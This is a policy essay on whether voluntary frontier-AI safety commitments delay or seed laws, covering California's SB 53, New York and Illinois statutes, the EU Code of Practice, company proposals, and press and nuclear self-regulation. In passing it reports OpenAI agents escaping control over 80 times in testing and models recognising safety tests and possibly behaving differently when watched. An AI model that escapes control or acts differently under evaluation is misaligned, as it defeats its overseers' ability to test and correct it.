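Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Joint Commitment an innovative solution and in many ways a positive step, but acknowledged that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The strongest practical argument for this view is speed, since Congress had not agreed on a bill and companies can hire an auditor within months. Companies can also revise their controls as models change, whereas a statute that specified particular tests might soon become outdated. Johnson's remark about the earlier House report gives this argument some support.

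Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes the opposite view. His Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, examines attempts to regulate frontier AI and the need to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. It was online by September 22, a week before the White House meeting, so it is not a response to the Joint Commitment.

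Wheeler's concern still applies to it. An outside auditor can tell directors whether a control works, but directors normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Even a well-informed board might reject a safeguard that protected the public at great cost to the company. A statute could require such a safeguard, or empower someone outside the company to require it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, also from September 2026, argues that voluntary rules can be useful at first but were never meant to be permanent, and that treating them as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability. Duball quotes a response to the agreement from Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society. Pascal said that only legal liability, regulation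 and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an agreement can be worth having now even if it is a bad reason to go without a law later. The disagreement is mainly about whether accepting the agreement makes a law less likely.

### Britain puts international principles first

Britain has postponed a law without yet getting a comparable promise from companies. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

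Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham set out the plan on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office.

There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would reach them mainly through what they sell in Britain, and a bill written after an international agreement could follow its terms. But if the talks drag on, the government will have lost time for nothing. Britain says it plans to legislate later, which is more than the Trump administration offered, but it has set no deadline. Setting a date for the bill would let ministers pursue the compact while keeping pressure on companies.

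### Delaying a law or getting something without one

Agreements like these may delay laws that governments would otherwise have passed, or they may let governments that do not intend to legislate get something from an industry. The same promises can harm the public in the first case and help it in the second.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and an agreement would be worth 20 if no law replaces it. If the agreement cuts the law's chance of passing from 50% to 20%, it lowers the expected benefit from 50 to 36 (20% of 100 plus 80% of 20). If it instead cuts the chance from 5% to 3%, it raises the expected benefit from 5 to about 22. But even when a law is this unlikely, a weak agreement can do slight harm. If companies promise hardly more than they already do, so that the agreement is worth only 1, the expected benefit falls from 5 to about 4.

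Germany fits the first interpretation best, although much of what industry promised would have happened anyway. The Biden administration wanted legislation but could not count on Congress, so in 2023 it accepted what companies would agree to in the meantime. The second interpretation also fits the Trump administration, which opposed legislation but still obtained a promise of outside audits. If companies carry out those audits, the public will probably be better off than with no agreement that autumn.

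However, a government that opposes a law may also want an agreement to help it resist people who support one. Trump signed the Joint Commitment five weeks before the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These opinions gave the administration a reason to show that it was acting, whether or not there was a bill to hold back.

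The agreement could therefore delay a law that did not yet exist when the companies signed. If the new Democratic Congress passes a safety bill, Trump could cite the Joint Commitment as a reason to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the veto would stand if just over a third of either house took the agreement as evidence that the companies were already doing enough.

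## Voluntary frameworks as the basis of later statutes

Both a president who vetoes an AI safety bill and the bill's sponsors can cite what companies already do voluntarily. On one view, voluntary frameworks bring legislation closer because legislatures can write their content into law. If developers already test their models and publish the results, opponents will struggle to argue that a law requiring this is unworkable, and legislators have a text to copy.

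### The argument for starting with voluntary rules

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued from the Paris summit of February 2025 that voluntary commitments can become the basis for statutes. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he describes this happening in stages. First, one company writes a policy for itself. Companies and governments then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul, and practices that work become normal in the industry. If too few companies follow these practices, or if they prove inadequate, a legislature makes them compulsory and perhaps adds to them.

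The reason to delay legislation is that nobody knows in advance which rules will work. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, an American law whose reviews have held up clean energy projects for years. A voluntary trial shows whether a rule is practical before it is fixed in law. A trial may also have legal effects without a new statute, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do.

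Wildeford's main precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and the government later based its rules on them. The early history suggests that legislation came sooner. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 12 years after the first scheduled passenger airline flight. Industry leaders had asked for the law because they thought aviation could not grow until the government made it safer.

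Companies may also want a law because it would raise their competitors' costs. Suppose a leading developer spends 20 on safeguards, its rival spends nothing, and the leader gains 1 in new business for every 4 that a law costs the rival. A law requiring safeguards that cost 20 would bring the leader 5, or 3 after paperwork that costs 2, so the leader should support it. A law requiring safeguards that cost 40 would bring the leader 10, but it would have to spend another 20 on safeguards and 2 on paperwork, for a net loss of 12. The leader therefore wants a law that matches its own practice and doesn't go much further.

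Wildeford has doubts about whether moving from voluntary frameworks to statutes will work for AI, because companies can withdraw their promises, models may improve faster than legislators can act, and a disaster might be too large to learn from. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start, but governments may need to step in earlier than they normally would.

### SB 1047 and what it would have added

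California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went well beyond what developers were doing voluntarily. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, much as they had already promised in the first frameworks. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and undergo an annual outside audit from 2026. The bill prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

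In opposing SB 1047, OpenAI wrote that the federal government should handle the subject. Many researchers and investors feared the bill would hurt developers who release their models openly. Newsom objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. These were the best-known objections, and none was that the White House and Seoul commitments made the bill unnecessary, as opponents should have argued if voluntary commitments forestall laws.

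The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, was the one who cited the commitments. He said he was asking large companies to do what they had already promised, and after the veto he called voluntary promises unenforceable. The commitments gave supporters an argument, but it did not persuade the governor. Opponents may have made more use of the commitments in private.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible. No company had tested such a rule voluntarily, so its failure fits Wildeford's account. But the provisions that failed were also those that would have burdened developers most, so they may have failed simply because the industry fought them hardest.

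### How the frameworks entered SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, their June 2025 report, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rewriting a second bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations.

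The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from making developers liable for harm to making them disclose what they do, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. The three most significant bills, in California, New York and Michigan, would all require major developers to publish safety protocols.

SB 53 contains the most direct evidence that voluntary frameworks were codified. In its findings, the legislature said that major developers had already committed to publishing frameworks as good practice, but that some of their reporting was inconsistent or inadequate. It gave these shortcomings as a reason to make such reporting mandatory. At least in California, then, legislators treated the voluntary effort as a model for the law.

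SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must cover roughly what the better voluntary ones did, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests, safeguards, the security of model weights and who in the company is responsible. The law also added duties beyond those in the voluntary frameworks. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must send the state's emergency services office assessments of the risks from using their models, normally every three months. They must also report serious incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law gives some protection to employees who report dangers.

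California's SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework, follow it and explain any important change to it, but sets no minimum standard for what the framework promises. The developer still chooses the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its strictest commitment, a promise to pause, in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

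### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is nearly identical to SB 53. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main differences are that New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations (three times California's maximum), and creates an office to oversee developers.

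Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It adds an annual outside audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors must confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that commits to little can therefore pass easily, but it is no longer the only judge of whether it met its commitments.

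The European Union arrived at similar documents in a different way. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any developer had a safety framework, and negotiators agreed on duties for the most capable general-purpose models in December 2023, when developers had barely begun to adopt frameworks. The frameworks could hardly have hastened the law, but they did help to supply its details. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for signatories to define tiers of risk by what models can do. They must include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

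The Code covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its voluntary framework two months after the Code appeared. If the Code prompted this change, the law was influencing voluntary frameworks as well as being based on them.

| Law | What is compulsory | What the company decides | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
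|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework, reporting serious incidents | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with an oversight office | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with an annual outside audit | The standards that auditors apply | Enforcement close to that of the other two states | Signed on July 6, 2026 |
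| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, through the Code or in another way | Risk tiers and most safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine developers since August 2026 |

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand information and judge whether a company's measures are adequate, while California mainly checks whether a company keeps its own stated commitments. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

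*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the states' approach. Bailey calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is close to Wildeford's argument. The voluntary period supports it only in part, because it showed that companies can write and publish frameworks but provided much less evidence about whether those frameworks make disasters less likely.

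### The first test of enforcement

No authority seems to have fined a developer under any of these laws. The first big case came from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

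The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta may have preferred these laws because they offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fine of $1 million. The unfair competition law also covers practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter to the case.

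Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major developer had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If Bonta wins, a company's public promises about safety could become enforceable in a way that SB 53 alone does not make them. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but private groups may try the same approach as Bonta. Four days earlier, four advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

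The dispute over information is better evidence of how well SB 53 works. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta announced that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. He says the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. SB 53 was meant to keep the state informed, but it evidently had not given the state enough information.

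One reason may be the law's definition of a serious incident. Its category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, published six days before the lawsuit, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to develop a stronger system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws.

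### When a modest law forestalls a stricter one

That later law may never be passed. Codification can itself forestall legislation if it sets the rules at a level companies already accept and lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

New York offers the best evidence that this has happened. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill six months later, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which California had enacted in the meantime. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Voluntary practice had determined how strict California's law was, and that law then became roughly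 the limit of what New York would accept.

California's own law had already moved towards the industry's position. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies and dropped provisions on safety and liability. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees protected when they report dangers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

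Illinois is the main evidence on the other side. Its law copied the other two and revived the annual audits that SB 1047 would have introduced the same year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a unanimous vote in the state's House and a nearly unanimous one in its Senate. The shared text probably helped, because legislators could debate one addition instead of a whole new system. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently deliberate set, in which each state adds something to the same definitions and core duties. CSIS finds similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

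Congress could end this process by enacting roughly what the three states require and forbidding them to require more. Preemption is easier to defend once there is a federal standard, because critics can no longer accuse its supporters of leaving AI unregulated. Trump has tried to block state AI laws without such a standard, but Zhang and colleagues point out that displacing them generally takes an act of Congress.

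In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the incoming members to favour heavy regulation but notes that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, and welcomes this as a chance for a light law. A bill that both sides can accept might well resemble SB 53. Such a bill would extend the existing rules to the whole country, and Illinois could keep its audits if states were allowed to go further. A bill that barred stricter state rules could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

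### What developers asked for in 2026

By the summer of 2026, leading developers were asking for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans within five weeks. All three called for independent testing before release and a single American-led body that would set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

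*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five companies in November. The last column of the table is a judgement about how far each proposal goes beyond what its author already does or must do.

| Company | Main requests | Would it bind the company further? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can test models and block releases, and outside assessors assigned at random | Yes, considerably |
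| OpenAI | A larger role for the government's existing testing centre, and state laws requiring frameworks, incident reports and audits | Somewhat |
| Google | A body funded by industry and supervised by government, with self-certification and annual audits | Somewhat |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | Licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that train them | Yes, if it still wants them |
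| Meta | Government access to partly trained models, without a review before release | Very little |

Anthropic's proposal would change the company's own position most. An agency could block a release over its executives' objections, and assessors would be assigned at random so that a company couldn't choose a sympathetic one. Anthropic also wants companies to report stolen model weights within 15 days. It opposes federal preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal.

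OpenAI's requests are closer to existing law. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead towards a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the states' shared framework as the basis for that standard. OpenAI's three requirements for state laws are already in force or forthcoming in Illinois, so copying them in another state would add little. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI does not address whether the federal testing centre should be able to halt a release, although according to Constantin, Altman's plan included some power to restrict dangerous models.

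Under Google's plan, a developer would certify to a new regulator that a significantly more capable model was ready for release. The government could not block the release at its discretion. Auditors would at first focus on whether the developer had followed its own process, as in Illinois. But the plan does provide for government supervision, which the standards body that Google is setting up with OpenAI and Anthropic will lack.

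Microsoft's request for licences would be among the strictest proposals if it were current, but Pielemeier and colleagues had to take it from a 2023 document, and the company now has much more to lose. Meta would give officials early access to models and help from its technical staff. It argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month", so its proposal would give officials no new way to act on a danger they found.

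A company that asks for regulation gives up nothing if Congress ignores the request. Companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of whether they support regulation, and those responses are mixed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it and then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Both companies now support outside audits, which have become less of a burden to them since they began using outside reviewers voluntarily. This pattern fits the economic version of the codification thesis, in which companies support laws close to their own practice. Anthropic's call for an agency that could block its models fits that version much less well.

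### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they cover at the public's expense. He blamed the company for a rush of state bills that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

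Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian developer, among the competitors that, like Sacks, have objected to the recent calls for regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, has a similar distrust but reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI leaders should put their own companies in order instead of passing the problem to politicians.

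The claim that these laws crush small competitors is weak so far, because most start-ups are well below California's $500 million revenue threshold. Companies near the threshold have a fair complaint, since compliance that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company just above it and only 0.01% from one with $50 billion in revenue. Requiring an agency to approve releases could do more damage to competition. A three-month delay might inconvenience Google but be disastrous for a company with one product, so the effect would depend heavily on which models needed approval and how quickly the agency had to decide.

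Capture more plausibly explains how little the laws demand. Companies wrote the frameworks, lobbied over the bills that copied them, and still decide most of their own thresholds and safeguards. If that is capture, the same objection applies to voluntary pledges, including the 2026 Joint Commitment that Sacks praised, because companies have even more control over their content.

California's approach also depends on officials who understand the technology well enough to challenge companies' claims, and developers are hiring from the same small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the 2025 California report and contributed to the 2026 Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. Neither move shows that their earlier work was biased, but a state that loses its experts to the companies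 will find it harder to check what those companies say.

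## How far the comparison between the press and AI holds

Tambini's essay for the LSE Media Policy Project explains why press self-regulation keeps failing. Applied to AI, the same argument would run as follows:

1. Self-regulation works if an industry has a shared interest in public trust, or if it needs to avoid a law.
2. Frontier developers gain more from breaking their own rules than they lose when customers find out.
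3. A widely held value makes the threat of an AI law hollow, as press freedom does for newspapers.
4. Self-regulation by frontier developers is therefore likely to fail.

The first premise omits fear of the harm itself, a motive that matters in AI. This fear seems to explain some of the safeguards developers applied in 2025, but it restrains only the companies that feel it. The premise may also overrate shared trust. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, research on several industries suggests that a programme needs, above all, a direct way to punish members who ignore it. Trade associations that punish members may break antitrust law, so effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation instead. An industry that values its reputation may therefore still need a threat to control its worst members.

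### Whether anything makes the threat of an AI law hollow

Press freedom is a powerful objection because it can be raised against almost any press law. Tambini thought that even striking off journalists for breaking a code would be anathema. There is no similar taboo against restricting AI models. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and in August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

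The fear of slowing innovation is an objection to burdensome laws, so legislators can answer it by writing a less burdensome one, as California did when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. It limits how strict a law can be, but some threats of a law are still credible.

Competition with China is a stronger objection to the laws that would restrain developers most, such as licensing, than to lighter ones, because strict laws could delay American models. But it also gives the government a reason to control AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most capable models and stricter export controls on chips, and calls American leadership in computing a safety strategy. The Commerce Department has also used export controls against Anthropic. Rivalry with China may therefore make a strict safety statute less likely and a sudden order from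 the executive branch more likely. Such an order can frighten companies, but they can't learn from it what conduct would prevent another.

Free speech is the closest equivalent to press freedom for AI companies. In the United States, they can argue that the Constitution protects what their models write, but courts have not settled the question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. Laws that require disclosure may be more vulnerable to free speech challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other contested content. An AI developer could make a similar argument against having to publish its views on risk, but it would have more trouble using that argument against a requirement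 to store model weights securely.

Some people also oppose an AI regulator because they fear political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. This argument resembles the case against a press law, and it will get stronger as more people use AI to learn about politics, because a government that can block a model may be able to influence what the model tells them about that government. However, the objection is mainly about who would control the agency, so secure independence would answer much of it. Many British publishers, by contrast, objected even to a statute that only checked their regulator.

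The third premise is therefore false as a general claim about AI. Three American states have passed laws, and the federal government has stopped releases. The premise is closer to true of a federal statute that would let officials block a model on published safety grounds, which is probably the law developers would need to fear most.

### Whether breaking the rules pays

A newspaper that breaks its code may get a story that sells, whereas a developer that breaks its framework usually saves time or money, for example by releasing a model before finishing a test. The developer's customers would probably never notice the breach.

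Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a product's users from those that hurt other people. Customers can punish companies for the first kind. For instance, they can compare how often chatbots make things up, although businesses find it harder to foresee the effects of using AI widely. Market pressure does much less to prevent harm to other people. The Leveson Inquiry made the same point about newspapers, whose victims are usually not their readers.

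Suppose that skipping a test lets a company release a model a month earlier, which is worth $200 million to the company, and raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the company $10 billion, skipping the test adds $100 million to the company's expected losses, so it still profits by skipping. If the disaster would also cost other people $50 billion, the total expected loss is $600 million, three times what the company gains. Making the company liable for all the damage would help only up to the value of what it owns, since it could not pay more than that.

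No study seems to have measured whether customers leave a developer that breaks a safety promise. The chemical industry offers some evidence about investors. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that after each accident, the share prices of companies with related operations fell, no matter whose fault it was. These losses became much smaller after the industry launched the Responsible Care programme. Yet members improved no faster than other companies, so investors may have credited the programme with improvements it did not cause. A shared reputation gives AI developers a reason to set up a joint programme, but not necessarily to make it demanding.

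The second premise thus seems right about severe risks to outsiders and mostly wrong about everyday reliability. Safety frameworks mainly address the severe risks.

### Secrecy, timing and expertise

Anyone can check a newspaper article against the code of ethics, but a developer's tests take place inside the company. A closer comparison is phone hacking, which was also hidden from outsiders and which the Press Complaints Commission failed to uncover. Even access to a model may not be enough to judge its safety. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with an accuracy of nearly 80%, and warns that models may behave differently when they do. The public cannot punish misconduct it cannot see, so AI self-regulation depends more on a threat from the state than press self-regulation does. Legislators cannot see the misconduct either, so the threat will work poorly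 unless someone has a right to inspect developers.

The timing of harm also increases this dependence. British politicians usually threatened newspapers after a scandal, when the industry could still apologise, pay damages and reform, although none of this restored anyone's privacy. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, a law passed afterwards does nothing for the people who have died. Developers therefore need to face a credible threat of legislation before the disaster. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may create that threat early enough, but nobody can count on a smaller incident coming first.

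Press councils judge complaints about past events. Under a safety framework, a company has to predict what might happen, and experts can disagree about that in good faith. When a company doesn't run a test, there is also no obvious victim to complain. These differences also make developers more dependent on outside pressure, so legislators should tie the threat of law to procedures they can check, such as completing a named test before release.

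The small number of developers has the opposite effect. Twelve companies had frameworks at the end of 2025, whereas Britain's news publishers own about 900 titles. A few large companies can watch one another more easily, and each knows that its failure could bring a law on them all, so a weaker threat can hold an agreement together. However, the developers work in several countries. British publishers with Irish editions had to take an Irish law seriously because they sold papers there, but people anywhere can download a Chinese model whose weights are public. So American companies may refuse to restrain themselves unless their government can also influence foreign rivals.

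Officials' lack of technical knowledge weakens any threat of legislation. Members of Parliament could read the *News of the World* for themselves, but Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier's view that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI risks or judging developers' safeguards. A legislature without this expertise may accept a weak framework because it can't recognise the weakness. The lack of expertise can also become a reason to delay regulation. OpenAI wants compulsory testing to begin only once the federal testing centre has enough expertise and capacity. That condition is sensible if Congress pays for the experts, but otherwise it would delay testing indefinitely.

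Finally, some developers ask for law, and a law that a company wants is not a threat to it. These developers have less need of a threat to accept regulation, but only up to the level they request. Under OpenAI's plan, the testing centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and a company could release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI could still regulate itself to avoid a stricter law than the one it proposes.

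AI developers seem to depend more on outside pressure than newspapers do, and an occasional warning from legislators is less likely to be enough for them. The American nuclear industry regulates itself under constant pressure rather than occasional warnings.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They feared that another accident anywhere could close every plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one chief executive told the others. The companies already had a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so they were not trying to prevent statutory regulation.

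*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US government commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's inspections at the time. Teams of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 sites every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. Some inspectors were on loan from other operators, and INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that many government agencies face.

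INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Its president showed the grades to the chief executives of all 26 companies at a private meeting each year, where those with a 4 had to explain themselves. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". The companies' jointly owned insurer also charged less for highly rated plants and expected policyholders to belong to INPO.

Embarrassment did not always work. From December 1984, inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, but its managers resisted change. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, while the NRC had the legal power to keep the plant closed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

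Nuclear plants did become more reliable after Three Mile Island. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) cites research showing that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell, and fell most at plants where it had been highest. But the paper also credits changes at the NRC, mergers that gave plants to more experienced operators, and new financial rewards for keeping reactors running, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

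Taylor and Wolak asked why banks had nothing similar before the financial crisis of 2008. Their answer points to conditions that also help to compare AI with the press:

| Condition | US nuclear operators | British newspapers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one company's failure ruin the others? | Yes, the public could turn against every plant | Rarely, since readers can buy another title | Possibly, after a severe accident |
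| Can society do without the industry? | Yes, it has other sources of electricity | No, a democracy needs news | Less easily as more of the economy uses AI |
| How much can a company gain by taking risks? | Little while regulators controlled prices | An exclusive story | A lead in a very large market |
| Who can stop a company at once? | The NRC | Only a court, in particular cases | The federal government, on unclear criteria |

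In the second and third rows, AI developers resemble banks more than nuclear operators. Trout suggests that governments may come to see the AI industry as too important to fail, which would make a threat to shut it down less believable.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing severe AI risks, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. It responds to critics of comparisons with nuclear weapons by comparing AI with civilian power stations instead. This answers the critics only partly, because inspectors can visit every power station, while a stolen or published model can run on computers they do not know about.

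The nuclear case shows how an industry can police itself strictly even when it has no hope of avoiding regulation. The industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), still worked under the threat of stricter rules, and Trout cites research arguing that this continuing threat is crucial to keeping the system going. Parliament had to renew its threat to British newspapers after each scandal, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could act at any time, so nuclear operators could not simply wait for politicians to lose interest.

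INPO's experience also complicates the case for publishing everything. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, and its staff wrote them so tactfully that the reports hid how bad some plants were. The reports became franker once INPO gave them only to the plant's owner. Press councils, by contrast, publish their rulings because publicity is usually their only penalty. AI companies' public risk reports may hide serious problems behind tactful wording, as INPO's early reports did.

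James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, has said that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". Recent events support him. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman was defending plans for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was strong. Self-regulation can therefore weaken public oversight even when the law stays the same, and here it was doing so while new companies were hesitating to take part.

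Self-regulation can end badly when the threat of law fades, as it did with the toxic ash from American coal plants. After political opposition blocked rules on the ash, electricity companies relied on a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. The plan was in place in 2008 when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Nobody can be sure that a rule would have prevented the spill.

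### Who would judge the developers

Most AI companies' frameworks lack even the separate body that a press council provides. Rost uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that outsiders know what a company does, that the company must justify itself to someone, and that someone can impose consequences. He finds the voluntary commitments fail all three requirements. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, for example, no outside body could demand an explanation.

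Outside audits have since filled part of the gap, but auditors do a different job from a press council. Suppose an employee believes that a company released a model before finishing a promised test. An auditor might find this during a yearly review and tell the board. A body like a press council would accept the employee's complaint, make the company answer it and publish a decision. The employee can go to a regulator, a court or a journalist, but no industry body handles complaints this way across the leading AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, which several of them founded in 2023 to work on safety, has in Trout's view "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

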